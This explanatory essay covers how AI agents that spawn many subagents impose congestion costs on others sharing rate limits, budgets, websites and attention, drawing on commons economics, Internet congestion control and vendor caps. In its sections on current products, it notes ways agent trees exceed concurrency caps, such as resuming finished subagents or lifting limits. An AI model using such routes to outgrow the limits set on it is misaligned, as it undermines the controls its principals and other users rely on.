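# When AI Agents Launch Many Copies: The Costs to Others Who Share the Same Resources

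## What one more copy costs everyone else

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal someone has set by acting in steps. It reads files, runs programs or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next step. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents, to do part of their work. *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines subagents as "separate agent instances that your main agent can spawn". Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, each subagent works from its own instructions in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns a summary. Subagents can launch their own subagents. The first agent and all its descendants form an agent tree, and the person or organisation the tree works for is its principal.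 Agents that run on the same model are copies of each other, even if neither launched the other. By default, a general-purpose subagent in Claude Code runs on the same model as its parent, so the two are copies.

Launching a copy takes seconds. According to Anthropic, one Claude Code command has Claude split a large change to a program among 5 to 30 subagents. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that an organisation using the company's hosted agent service can make up to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and the environments they run in. By contrast, employers in a 2026 survey by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, took a median of 39 days from opening a nonexecutive post to having an offer accepted. Unlike a new employee, a copy also does its thinking on hardware that other people are using.

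A small number of agents can crowd a connection. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) puts a single programming session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, spread over dozens of requests that each depend on the answer to the one before. On April 15, 2026, the researchers started eleven Claude Code agents at once, using one account key and one network proxy. Three failed partway, two when the connection dropped and one on a server error, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The service had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn, and the researchers think that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

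In that case, the people who launched the agents also bore the waste. If eleven strangers had owned the agents, three of them would have borne the loss from congestion that all eleven caused. Economists call such a loss an external cost, or negative externality, which is the part of an action's cost that falls on people other than the one who chose it.

### What the copies share

Computing capacity and online services become congested and then recover. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes customers of a cloud service competing for limited memory on the chips that run the models. One customer who hoards memory makes the others queue, but the queue clears without lasting damage when demand falls. Overload, when demand exceeds what a resource can serve, can still be serious while it lasts. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues,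 2026) points to programs that collected training data from small code-hosting websites so aggressively that they accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

A rate limit is a ceiling on how many requests, or how much text, a service accepts from one account in a given time. A common way to enforce it is the token bucket, where the tokens are permits, not fragments of words. The bucket holds a certain number of permits, each request removes one, and new permits are added at a steady rate until the bucket is full. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains that the size of the bucket sets how large a burst can get through, while the refill rate sets the rate a user can sustain. For one group of requests that only look things up, AWS lists a bucket of 100 that refills at 20 a second. Fifty agents that each send one request a second would empty a full bucket in a little over three seconds.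 After that, 20 requests would get through each second and the server would refuse the other 30, and launching fifty more agents would not increase the number that get through.

Servers have a standard way to refuse excess requests, the status code 429, "Too Many Requests", which the HTTP Working Group defined in 2012. The group maintains the protocol that carries web traffic. The server may also state how long to wait. devtool.tech's *429 Too Many Requests* repeats a caveat from the standard, which does not define how a server identifies the user or counts requests. That gap matters more when one principal can appear as fifty agents than it did when a user was a person at a browser.

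Anthropic counts usage per organisation, and a subagent's requests fall under the same limits as its parent's, so a tree of agents can't increase its allowance by launching more agents. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation may send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 tokens of new input a minute, which averages 50,000 each for ten agents and 5,000 each for a hundred. This limit gives other customers some protection, but it does less for colleagues because they share the allowance. Anthropic therefore lets an organisation cap usage by its own departments. An organisation with 40,000 tokens a minute, for example, might limit one workspace to 30,000.

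Other resources are stocks that users can run down, such as the budget under a monthly spending cap. An organisation on the tier with a $500 cap loses access once it has spent that amount, and retrying a request won't work until the first of the next month. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a team of agents with a daily pool of credits, and of agents that manage a power grid and draw on the same reservoir.

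Credits come back on a date, whatever anyone did with them. A reservoir or a fish stock is less forgiving, because heavy use today also reduces what grows back. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) places four agents around an electricity reserve of this sort. Willis and colleagues give the pattern an exact form. In their model n players share a stock S that can never exceed k. A restrained player takes S/2n in a round and a greedy one takes S/n. Whatever remains, call it S′, then grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), or to k if that is smaller. Starting from a full stock:

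- If everyone is restrained, half remains and grows back to k.
- If half the players are greedy, a quarter remains, and the stock recovers only to five eighths of k.
- If everyone is greedy for a single round, nothing remains and nothing ever grows back.

Human attention is probably the least protected of the shared resources. A person can check only so much work in a day and can't save unused attention for tomorrow. Claude Code has a screen that lists every running session and marks those that need the user's input. With thirty sessions open, thirty questions may be waiting for one person. A principal who opens too many sessions uses up their own attention, but an agent that writes to a stranger uses up the stranger's, and a person can't automatically refuse requests the way a server can with a 429 error.

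### The fishery and the pasture

Economists described this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. *Sustainability and Common-Pool Resources* sorts resources by how hard it is to keep users out and how much each person's use reduces what is left for others. Common-pool resources rank high on both. A small public website and a stranger's inbox both fit this description. A paid AI service fits only in part, because the provider can turn customers away, but the customers it accepts all share the same machines.

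In a 1951 field study of the lobster fisheries of Prince Edward Island, the economist H. Scott Gordon found that landings had not risen in years, although the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). The explanation is that a fisherman deciding whether to join a fishery looks at the average catch, because that is what a newcomer can expect to take home. One more boat adds less than that to the total catch, since some of the newcomer's fish would otherwise have gone to boats already there. So people keep joining until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing. At that point the fishery yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus of revenue over cost (Gordon, 1954, *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*).

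In Gordon's model, the fish population is P = a − bL, where L is the catch, and the catch is L = cEP, where E is fishing effort. The catch per unit of effort is therefore ac/(1 + bcE), which falls as effort rises. With free entry, effort rises until this average equals q, the cost of one unit of effort. The surplus is largest at a lower level of effort, where the extra catch from one more unit, ac/(1 + bcE)², equals q.

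Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, made a similar argument about cattle. A herdsman who adds an animal to a common pasture collects all the proceeds, which Hardin scores as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share the damage. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. Hardin expected ruin, although the political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented commons that their users had sustained. In Gordon's milder result, the fishery may survive, but nobody profits from it. A crowded server is closer to Gordon's case, but a stock like the one in Willis and colleagues' model can be ruined, as in Hardin's.

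Hardin also applied the argument to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. His examples are sewage, chemicals, fumes and "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs." Unwanted messages from agents are pollution in this sense too.

### A worked example

Suppose N copies share one service. Each copy earns 10 − 0.1N, because every additional copy slows the others slightly, and each costs its owner (the principal) 2 to run. A copy therefore nets 8 − 0.1N, and all N copies together net N(8 − 0.1N) = 8N − 0.1N².

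An owner who had the service to themselves would launch copies until one more added nothing to their total gain. That gain changes at the rate 8 − 0.2N, which reaches zero at N = 40. Each copy then nets 4, for a total gain of 160, the most this service can yield.

Now suppose m owners share the service, and each chooses a number of copies, n, taking the others' numbers as given. Launching one more copy brings its owner a net 8 − 0.1N but takes 0.1 off each of the n copies the owner already runs, so the owner does best to stop where 8 − 0.1N = 0.1n. If the owners are identical, N = mn, so n = 80/(m + 1). Three owners would launch 20 copies each, and nine would launch 8 each. Under open access, as in Gordon's fishery, newcomers keep joining until a copy earns only the 2 it costs, which happens at N = 80.

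| Owners | Copies each | Copies in all | Net gain per copy | Total gain | Loss that one more copy causes to other owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 | 4 | 160 | 0 |
| Three | 20 | 60 | 2 | 120 | 4 |
| Nine | 8 | 72 | 0.8 | 57.6 | 6.4 |
| Open access | – | 80 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The last column is the external cost, meaning the harm to other owners' copies. Take the three owners with 20 copies each. If one of them launches a twenty-first, all 60 existing copies lose 0.1, a loss of 6 in total. The owner takes into account the 2 lost by their own 20 copies, which cancels the 2 that the new copy would net, but ignores the 4 lost by the other 40. Because owners ignore only the harm to others, a single owner stops at 40 copies without any outside rule, while nine owners with eight copies each run 72, which is far too many. A charge of 4 per copy would bring open access back to 40.

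The same arithmetic gives each owner a reason to break an agreement to limit copies. If four owners agree to run 10 copies each and split the 160, each makes 40. An owner who breaks the agreement and runs 25 copies makes 62.5, while each of the other three makes 25. Once all four choose for themselves, they settle at 16 copies each and make 25.6, so even the owner who broke the agreement ends up with less than the original 40.

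On real services, the harm one more copy does to others depends on how close the service is to its limit. In Agyemang and colleagues' simulations, five agents sharing a limit of 50 requests a minute all finished their work, but when ten agents shared the same limit, all of them failed. The simulated agents stopped for good at the first unrecoverable error, so the drop is probably steeper than it would be for agents that wait and try again. Still, it is plausible that one more copy does no harm well below the limit and can do a great deal near it. The harm can also be uneven. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time and let them pay a fee for a guaranteed place in the queue. In some runs, two agents fast-tracked each other while the rest waited.

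### When the number of claimants is a choice

Older theory also let the number of users vary. Gordon's fishermen could enter or leave the fishery freely. Hardin's subject was population, and his abstract compares people who breed freely to herders who keep adding animals to a shared pasture. He wanted everyone to give up that freedom. But it takes many years for a child to claim a share of anything, and a fisherman needs a boat, while launching a copy of an agent takes one command.

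A copy's earnings also go to whoever launched it, whereas a new fisherman keeps his own catch, so the boats already on the water have no reason to invite more. This undermines any rule that divides a resource equally among agents. Say a service splits 100 requests a minute this way. Two owners with one agent each get 50. If one of them launches eight more agents, that owner gets 90 and the other gets 10. The other owner's obvious response is to launch copies too, and both can keep adding more as long as copies are cheap, while the total stays at 100.

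The person who benefits may not know it is happening. Willis and colleagues describe AI assistants that act for different users and share a rate-limited service, with no way to agree on how much each should take. The assistants make decisions too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so users can realistically supervise only the general instructions they give. A user who asked for a thorough job may never have considered how many agents that would involve, or who else was using the service.

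### Four answers

There are four competing answers to this problem. The launching agent could choose to start a copy only when the benefit to its principal exceeds the cost to everyone. The platform could impose hard limits, such as a concurrency cap (a limit on how many agents run at once) or an inherited budget, where each subagent's budget comes out of its parent's, so the total for the whole tree of agents cannot grow. Providers could charge for each use what it costs other people, and build more capacity where demand justifies it. Or the users of a resource could make and enforce their own rules.

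Which answer looks best depends partly on how often an owner gains from launching another copy, since there is little need for a rule against copies that gain the owner nothing. How well restraint works depends on whether agents do hold back when a resource is scarce. It may also matter that the agents are copies, because agents running on the same model might reason alike. There is a dispute over whether that helps them cooperate or just sends them all to the same server at once. Limits and charges designed for servers may also not work for human attention.

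## The case for restraint by the agent that launches copies

An agent about to start a copy has read the task and can judge whether the remaining work splits into pieces that a copy could do separately. The service that receives the copy's requests has no information about the task beyond those requests. Suppose a hundred copies are looking for a fault in a hospital's software while another hundred proofread a menu. If the service cuts every account back by the same amount, it slows both jobs equally. The agents, or the developers who instruct them, could have cut back only the proofreading.

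Agents can launch copies faster than users can approve them, which is another reason to leave the decision with the agent. Restraint also protects resources that nobody manages, such as a small website without a rate limit or a stranger's inbox. In principle, it takes few people to bring about, because a developer that trains a model to hold back changes the behaviour of every agent running on that model, whoever owns them.

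### The launch rule

A considerate agent starts another copy only if the expected gain to its principal exceeds the cost to the principal plus the cost to everyone else. An agent that serves only its principal leaves out the cost to everyone else.

In the earlier example with N copies on one service, one more copy nets 8 − 0.1N and takes 0.1 from each of the others. Under the launch rule, an owner adds copies only while 8 − 0.1N is greater than 0.1N, the total loss to the other copies, no matter who owns them. However many owners there are, they stop at a total of 40 copies, the same number a single owner would have chosen. Three owners would then share a gain of 160 instead of 120.

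To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate three quantities. The gain is what the next copy adds, which can be far less than the average per copy. If ten copies find thirty errors between them, the average is three, but the tenth may have found nothing that the others missed. The cost to the principal is easier to estimate, because the agent can measure it on a sample. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts, written by Claude, that run dozens to hundreds of agents. It advises users to try such a script on one directory before running it on a whole codebase.

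The harm to others is the hard part to judge, since the agent can't see who else is using the resource, how much they want or how badly a delay would affect them. tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Concurrency*, a practitioner's blog post, calls a shared rate allowance "a global resource that no single agent can observe". The agent has only indirect signs. A server may refuse its requests or report how many its account has left, though an account can have plenty left while the machines behind the service are crowded. Answers may also slow down. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, one of the biggest advances in managing network traffic after 1988 was the realisation that growing delay is a sign of congestion, and an earlier one than lost data. But the agent can infer from a slow answer only that there is a queue, not whether the others in it are in a hurry.

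Engineers and philosophers have found ways of holding back that get by with less information than the full rule requires.

### Congestion control on the Internet

In October 1986, traffic between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' own software. When the network was busy, packets of data arrived late. Senders assumed the late packets were lost and sent them again, which made the network busier.

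Part of their remedy adjusts the window, the number of packets a sender may have in transit at once. The sender halves its window when a packet is lost and adds about one packet per round trip as long as packets arrive, a rule called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. The sender has no information about its fair share, so it treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. This was a safe assumption because packets were rarely lost for any other reason.

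In a simple example, two senders, A and B, share a line that carries 20 packets per round. A starts with a window of 2 packets and B with 16. Each adds 1 to its window per round until the total exceeds 20, and then both halve their windows.

| Overload | A and B when it occurs | A and B after halving | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 18 | 2 and 9 | 7 |
| Second | 7 and 14 | 3.5 and 7 | 3.5 |
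| Third | 8.5 and 12 | 4.25 and 6 | 1.75 |
| Fourth | 9.25 and 11 | 4.625 and 5.5 | 0.875 |

Adding 1 to both windows doesn't change the gap between them, but halving both windows halves the gap, so the senders drift towards equal shares even though neither knows the other exists. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed that this happens from any starting point. In its model, users don't know how many other users there are and receive only a signal that the resource is overloaded or underloaded. For two users, Chiu and Jain measure fairness as (x₁ + x₂)² / 2(x₁² + x₂²), which is 1 when the shares are equal and ½ when one user has everything. In the run above, fairness rises from 0.62 to 0.99.

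Other combinations do worse. If both senders subtracted a fixed amount at each overload, the original gap of 14 would never close. If they multiplied their windows when raising them as well as when lowering them, B would always have eight times as much as A. Jacobson and Karels add that multiplying on the way up overshoots badly, because a network saturates easily and recovers slowly. Their method does leave some capacity idle. In the example, the total climbs from about 10 to 20 and then falls back, so roughly a quarter of the line is unused on average.

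For an agent tree, the natural equivalent of the window is the number of copies at work. Agyemang and colleagues built something close to this in HiveMind, a program that sits between a user's agents and the AI service. It raises the number of simultaneous requests by half a request at a time while answers are fast enough, and halves it after an error. The program counts all the user's agents together. This matters because if each copy ran its own additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the copies would end up with equal shares, and owners could again gain at their neighbours' expense by launching more of them.

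Senders also need a rule for failed requests. Backoff means waiting before trying again, usually longer after each failure. HiveMind waits d × 2ᵏ plus a random extra between 0 and d, up to a maximum, where k counts the attempts. If d is one second and k starts at 0, the first four waits are 1 to 2 seconds, 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 8 to 9. If the server specifies a wait time, HiveMind uses that instead.

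The wait doubles because a sender can't detect how many others are competing. Jacobson and Karels argue that when this number is unknown and constantly changing, only exponentially growing waits could keep a network stable. The random part of the wait keeps agents that failed together from all retrying together. According to tianpan.co, agents on the same model are prone to this because they take about the same time over each step and become synchronized even after a staggered start. HiveMind's random addition is rather small for a large tree of agents. If a hundred copies fail at the same instant and their next wait is 32 seconds plus the random addition, they all retry within the same second.

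In simulations with ten or more agents, HiveMind cut the share of agents that failed from 72–100 percent to 0–18 percent. Retrying with backoff mattered most, although Agyemang and colleagues had expected that limiting simultaneous requests would be enough. With that limit alone, 82 percent of the agents in an eleven-agent test still failed. The simulation was bound to favor retries because its agents stop at their first unrecoverable error, but the result still suggests that a developer who can add only one form of restraint should begin with backoff.

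Jacobson and Karels note in a footnote that even exponential backoff can't guarantee stability with an infinite population of users, a case they were glad not to face "yet". Agents that can multiply at will are still finite in number, but they bring us closer to that case.

### Going ahead at random

Sometimes agents must decide at the same moment, before any signal of congestion arrives. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) study N agents that can't communicate and must each decide, every round, whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity C. This is a version of the El Farol Bar problem, published by the economist W. Brian Arthur in 1994, in which people enjoy a bar only when it isn't crowded. If they all predict attendance the same way, they all go or all stay home.

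A simple solution is for each agent to make its request with probability C/N, independently of the others. On average, C agents then make a request. Overload still happens by chance, and we can use the binomial distribution to calculate how often.

With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent goes ahead with probability 1/3. The chance that none goes ahead is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. The chance of overload is therefore 7/27, or about 26 percent. With four agents and a capacity of two, each goes ahead with probability 1/2, so all 16 combinations of choices are equally likely. Three agents go ahead in four of them and all four do in one, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or about 31 percent.

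The C/N rule does no better in larger groups. With 100 agents and a capacity of 50, it produces overload in about 46 percent of rounds, because demand exceeds its average of 50 nearly half the time. Agents can reduce overload by going ahead less often. If each goes ahead with probability 0.4, average demand falls to 40, while the standard deviation, √(Np(1 − p)), stays close to 5. Demand of 51 or more is then over two standard deviations above the average, and overload occurs in only about 2 percent of rounds.

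Mori and Johnson note that going below C/N reduces overload but leaves capacity unused. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the service responds to overload. Some services refuse only the surplus requests and serve the other 50, while others fail completely and serve no one that round.

| Probability of going ahead | Rounds with overload | Average served if only the surplus fails | Average served if everyone fails |
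|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 48 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 2% | 40 | 39 |

On a service that cleanly refuses excess requests, the extra caution leaves ten units idle on average instead of two and achieves little except fewer refusals. On a fragile service, the same caution allows over 50% more agents to be served. An agent should therefore hold back much more from a fragile website than from a large cloud service that can refuse excess requests cleanly.

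Agents need to know both N and C to use this rule. Mori and Johnson gave their agents both numbers, but an agent on the open Internet would have to guess them. Agents must also choose independently, since demand swings more widely when they tend to choose alike. In most of the reported set-ups, language models using their own judgement overloaded the resource more often than the C/N rule would have. Mori and Johnson recommend that the model do no more than set the probability, and that a random number generator make the draw.

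### What if every agent did this?

People have long checked whether they are taking too much by asking, "What if everybody did that?" Immanuel Kant made a similar test the centre of his ethics in 1785, arguing that people should act only on principles they could also will everyone to follow.

In the worked example, nine owners who each consider only their own gain end up with just 57.6 between them. Suppose each instead asks what number would be best if all nine launched it. The best total is 40 copies, which is between four and five each. If each launches four, they run 36 copies and gain 158.4, nearly the maximum. Each owner needs a rough idea of how many others there are, but doesn't have to measure the harm they do to them.

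The question "What if everyone did this?" makes more sense when asked about a policy that responds to conditions than about a single act, where it can mislead. An agent that moves its large jobs to three in the morning today helps the others, even though the service would collapse at that hour if everyone did the same. But everyone could follow a policy such as adding copies slowly while answers are fast and halving their number when requests fail. Everyone could also follow the C/N rule, whereas "stay away" would leave the resource idle if everyone obeyed it.

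The question also works as an instruction to a model. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) put language models in charge of simulated communities that lived off a shared resource such as a fishery. The instruction made each model consider what would happen if all the others also took as many fish as they could. On average, communities given the instruction survived four months longer, gained 29 more units of the resource and were 24 percent more efficient. These averages exclude two cases in which survival was already at its maximum.

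Those models are old by now, and better ones may benefit less from the instruction. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o kept the fishery going for the full twelve months with or without it. Communities that collapsed typically took more than 70 percent of the fish in their first harvest, while those that lasted took less than half. An instruction of this kind probably helps most when a model can work out the consequences of taking too much but doesn't do so unprompted.

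### What vendors advise today

OpenAI publishes a table for developers on when to use several agents and when to prefer one. OpenAI recommends several agents for work that splits into independent, bounded tasks, or for searches that would finish sooner in parallel. One agent is better if each step depends on the one before, if the task is short, or if "agents would contend over the same mutable resource". The recommended default for most work is three subagents at a time, but developers can raise the number as far as they like. They can also add a message telling the model to start subagents only if the user explicitly asks for them.

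Claude Code includes a size guideline for its workflows. "Small" means fewer than 5 agents, "medium" fewer than 10 and "large" fewer than 50, and medium is the usual default. Anthropic describes the guideline as "advice, not a cap", so a user's request for a bigger job overrides it. Claude Code also shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't stop the run. Users who turn on ultracode, which has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, don't see the warning.

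Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to watch for overuse of subagents, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 might launch them to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and *Prompting Claude Opus 5* offers a sample instruction that reserves subagents for large, independent tasks, forbids using them to double-check the model's own work, and ends with "keep spawn counts low".

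Nearly all the reasons in this guidance concern the principal: too many agents waste the user's tokens, take longer or get in each other's way. These reasons cover the principal's side of the launch rule but not the cost to strangers. The nearest exception is another sample instruction in *Prompting best practices*, which has the agent ask its user before taking actions that affect shared systems, such as sending messages or changing shared infrastructure. But that instruction is meant for single risky actions. A tree of fifty agents could follow it and still take down a public website, because each agent only reads a page, which is harmless on its own.

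A developer could easily instruct an agent to use fewer copies when other people depend on the same service, and to halve their number at the first sign of strain. It is less clear why a developer would do this if competitors' agents don't show the same restraint.

### Agents that do not hold back

An agent that limits its copies may lose out to one that doesn't, as happened in the worked example when one owner broke an agreement to limit copies. Park's *Congestion Control*, a set of university lecture notes, gives a starker example with two senders. Each gets 5 megabits a second if both hold back, but if only one does, it gets 1 and the greedy sender gets 9.

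Random access is even easier to exploit. Suppose three agents share one place and an overloaded round serves nobody. If all three follow the C/N rule, each succeeds in 4/27 of the rounds. If one agent always goes ahead while the other two follow the rule, it succeeds in 4/9 of the rounds, three times as often. The other two never succeed. A principal who learned this might well switch to a less considerate agent.

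Yet the Internet ran into the same problem, and restraint spread anyway. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, says the conventional wisdom for years was that the network's stability depended on the widespread use of "socially responsible" congestion control. Systems Approach partly credits congestion control algorithms for the Internet's success.

One likely reason is that few people had to decide to be considerate. Jacobson and Karels put their algorithms into Berkeley Unix, and people who used that software limited their traffic without knowing it. The window rule takes only three lines of code, but ordinary users had little reason to remove them and most wouldn't have known how. AI is similar in that a few companies train the models that most agents run on, so a default they set would reach many principals. But an agent's user can override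 a default with a one-sentence instruction, and anyone can retrain a downloadable model to remove the restraint.

Unrestrained sending also brought less benefit than Park's numbers imply. Jacobson and Karels ran four simultaneous transfers over a line that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. Without congestion avoidance, senders repeated 4,000 of the 11,000 packets they sent, and unnecessary repeats took up about a quarter of the line's capacity. When all four senders used congestion avoidance, they repeated only 89 of 8,281 packets, and all the capacity went to useful data. The slowest transfer sped up from 0.5 to 4.5 kilobytes a second, while the fastest stayed at 8. The test doesn't show how one unrestrained sender would do among restrained ones, which is the case the objection is about.

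Jacobson and Karels wrote that senders can keep total traffic within a network's capacity but can't ensure that they share it fairly, because only the gateways, where the traffic comes together, have enough information to do that. To make sharing fair without relying on every sender's restraint, they planned for gateways to detect congestion early and discard packets as a signal to slow down. A sender that ignored the signal would lose most of its packets, while those that slowed down would get their fair share.

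## The case for hard limits set by the platform

A gateway that discards packets works without the sender's cooperation because every packet has to pass through it. The platforms that agents rely on, meaning the software that runs them and the services they call, can enforce limits in the same way. If a service accepts at most 100 requests a minute from each customer, that limit holds whether the customer's agents restrict their own use, try to take more than their share, malfunction or follow a hacker's instructions, and the service doesn't need to find out which.

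An agent's restraint doesn't prevent overuse when the agent makes a mistake. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats a news report about an engineering team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, by which time the bill had reached $47,000. If spending was steady, a $1,000 limit would have stopped the loop in under six hours.

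A hard limit is also easier to check than whether a model limits its own requests. Anyone can test a limit of 100 requests by sending 101. Testing the model's behavior takes experiments under many conditions, and the next version may behave differently.

### The fork bomb

Operating systems had to deal with self-copying programs half a century ago. In Unix, a running program is called a process, and a process can copy itself with an instruction called fork. A fork bomb is a program that only forks, in an endless loop. Every copy runs the same loop, so the number of processes doubles each round, from one to 1,024 after ten rounds and to over a million after twenty. The computer runs out of room long before that. *Overload Attacks*, from a handbook on Unix security, describes machines so full of processes that nobody else can log in.

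Ritchie (1977), in *On the Security of UNIX*, admitted that Unix, which he had helped create, was weakest at preventing users from crippling it, mainly because it didn't check for excessive use of resources. Any user could crash the machine by typing a few lines. The next major version of Unix limited how many processes each user could have. Under a limit of 50, a fork bomb stops growing at 50 processes and every later fork fails. The limit works whether the program is an attack, a bug or a serious calculation, which the system has no way to distinguish. A 1995 post on Bugtraq, a mailing list about computer security, advised setting the limit high enough that most users would never notice it, but low enough to stop a fork bomb.

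*Quine* (Ke, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents by running each one as an ordinary Unix process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can then limit agents even if they are buggy or hostile. An agent can launch a copy with Quine's own tool or by typing a command, and the kernel counts the new process either way. A limit built into the program that manages the agents can miss some of them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's limit on how many subagents can run at once blocks only those that Claude starts with one particular tool, and Claude can exceed the limit by resuming finished subagents.

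However, the kernel protects only the local computer. Quine's agents call a model on a remote AI service, and a process limit on the local machine does little to protect that service's other customers.

A limit also has to count the right thing. Daniel J. Bernstein, a programmer known for secure server software, criticised a standard Unix program that started a new process for each incoming connection. The program limited how many processes it started per second, but they still piled up when connections stayed open for a long time. Bernstein's replacement limited how many could run at once. The $47,000 loop involved four agents, which would fit under every concurrency cap in the products described below, so only a limit on total spending or running time would have stopped it.

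### What current products limit

Claude Code has separate limits for workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many subagents, and for subagents that Claude launches directly. By default, a workflow runs up to 16 agents at once, or fewer on a computer with few processors, and users can set this limit from 1 to 256. A single run can launch up to 1,000 agents in total. Outside workflows, a session can have up to 20 subagents running at once. If Claude tries to start another, the attempt fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. Subagents can launch their own subagents, down to three levels below the main conversation. Users can change both the 20-subagent limit and the three-level limit, and nothing limits how many subagents Claude launches over a whole session.

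With ultracode on, Claude Code hides the warning about large workflows and stops enforcing the limit of 20 subagents. In automatic permission mode, it also starts the first workflow without the user's approval. Anthropic doesn't list the workflow caps of 16 and 1,000 among the checks that ultracode lifts.

OpenAI's API, which lets developers' programs use its models, has a default limit of three subagents. The limit covers the whole tree apart from the first agent, so it doesn't rise when subagents launch their own subagents. OpenAI sets no maximum for the depth of the tree or the total number of subagents. Developers who turn on subagents also lose a setting that caps how many times the model can use its tools.

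OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, allows eight subagents at once. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes a further limit, based on the number of finished results waiting for delivery. The program warns its operator when 25 are waiting, and at 50 it blocks new launches until the operator has cleared enough of them. The advantage of this limit is that it responds to actual congestion, whereas a fixed limit applies even when nothing is waiting.

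| Product | Running at once, by default | Total | Levels of subagents | Reason the vendor gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code workflows | 16 (adjustable, 1 to 256) | 1,000 per run | – | Limits use of the local computer and prevents runaway loops |
| Claude Code subagents | 20 per session (adjustable, lifted by ultracode) | No limit | 3 (adjustable) | – |
| OpenAI's API | 3 per tree (adjustable, no maximum) | No limit | No limit | Suits most workloads |
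| OpenClaw | 8 (adjustable) | Launches stop at 50 undelivered results | 5 (users can only lower it) | Protects OpenClaw's own central program |

All these reasons concern the user's own computer, bill or results. OpenClaw calls its concurrency cap a "safety valve" because subagents share the resources of the program that runs them. Anthropic says its workflow caps limit the cost of a runaway script. Nobody mentions the AI service's other customers or the owners of the websites the agents visit.

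A cap meant to protect the user can also protect others. A workflow limited to 16 agents, for example, can't send 200 to a small website at once. But most of these caps are settings that the user can raise, and the user benefits from raising them while the people harmed have no say. A limit reliably protects others only if the user can't change it, as with the rate limits on an AI company's own servers.

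### Budgets that copies inherit

An agent can also get around a per-agent limit by launching copies. Ke gave a Quine agent eight turns to find an unusual file among 1,000, too few to look through them all. The agent launched ten copies, and some of those launched 25 more between them, making 36 agents on three levels. If every copy also had eight turns, the 36 agents had 288 turns in total.

The number of agents grows quickly with depth. Suppose each agent launches five others and this continues for five levels. The tree then has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents. If each has its own allowance of 100 requests a minute, the tree can send 390,600 requests a minute. If they all share one allowance of 100, each agent can send a request about once every 39 minutes.

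According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the program's default settings permit a tree of this shape, with five levels and five active subagents per agent. A separate concurrency cap allows only eight of the subagents to run at once. The limit of five applies only to active subagents, so an agent can replace those that finish, and the total could exceed 3,906 over time.

Inherited budgets are one way to make a tree share an allowance. Ye and Tan's version works as follows:

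1. The parent sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15 percent.
2. It divides the rest among its children, either equally, in proportion to how hard each piece of work looks, or according to what the children ask for.
3. A child that finishes returns whatever it didn't use to a common pool.
4. Children that need more can draw on the pool.

A parent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give 30,000 to each of three children. If one child finishes after using 20,000, it returns the other 10,000, and the parent then has 20,000. If another child launches three copies of its own, their budgets come out of its 30,000, so the limit for the whole tree is still 100,000.

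If a parent agent has budget B, spends s itself and gives its children B₁, B₂ and so on, it must keep s + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B. Applying this rule at each level, from the bottom of the tree to the top, shows that all the agents together can't spend more than the first agent received. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, uses the same inequality for a budget of risk and points out that it works only if a parent can't copy its balance when it delegates. A limit such as "at most 100 requests a minute" fails this condition if every child receives its own copy.

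Ye and Tan tried their scheme on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents, and the budgets never added up to more than the parent had. Actual token use was harder to control. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system halted it. The AI service reports how many tokens a call used only after the call ends, so a budget can block the next call but not the one in progress. The excess is small for one agent, but a hundred agents overrunning by as much would use 1.6 million extra tokens. A limit on the number of calls avoids this problem, because a program can count a call before making it.

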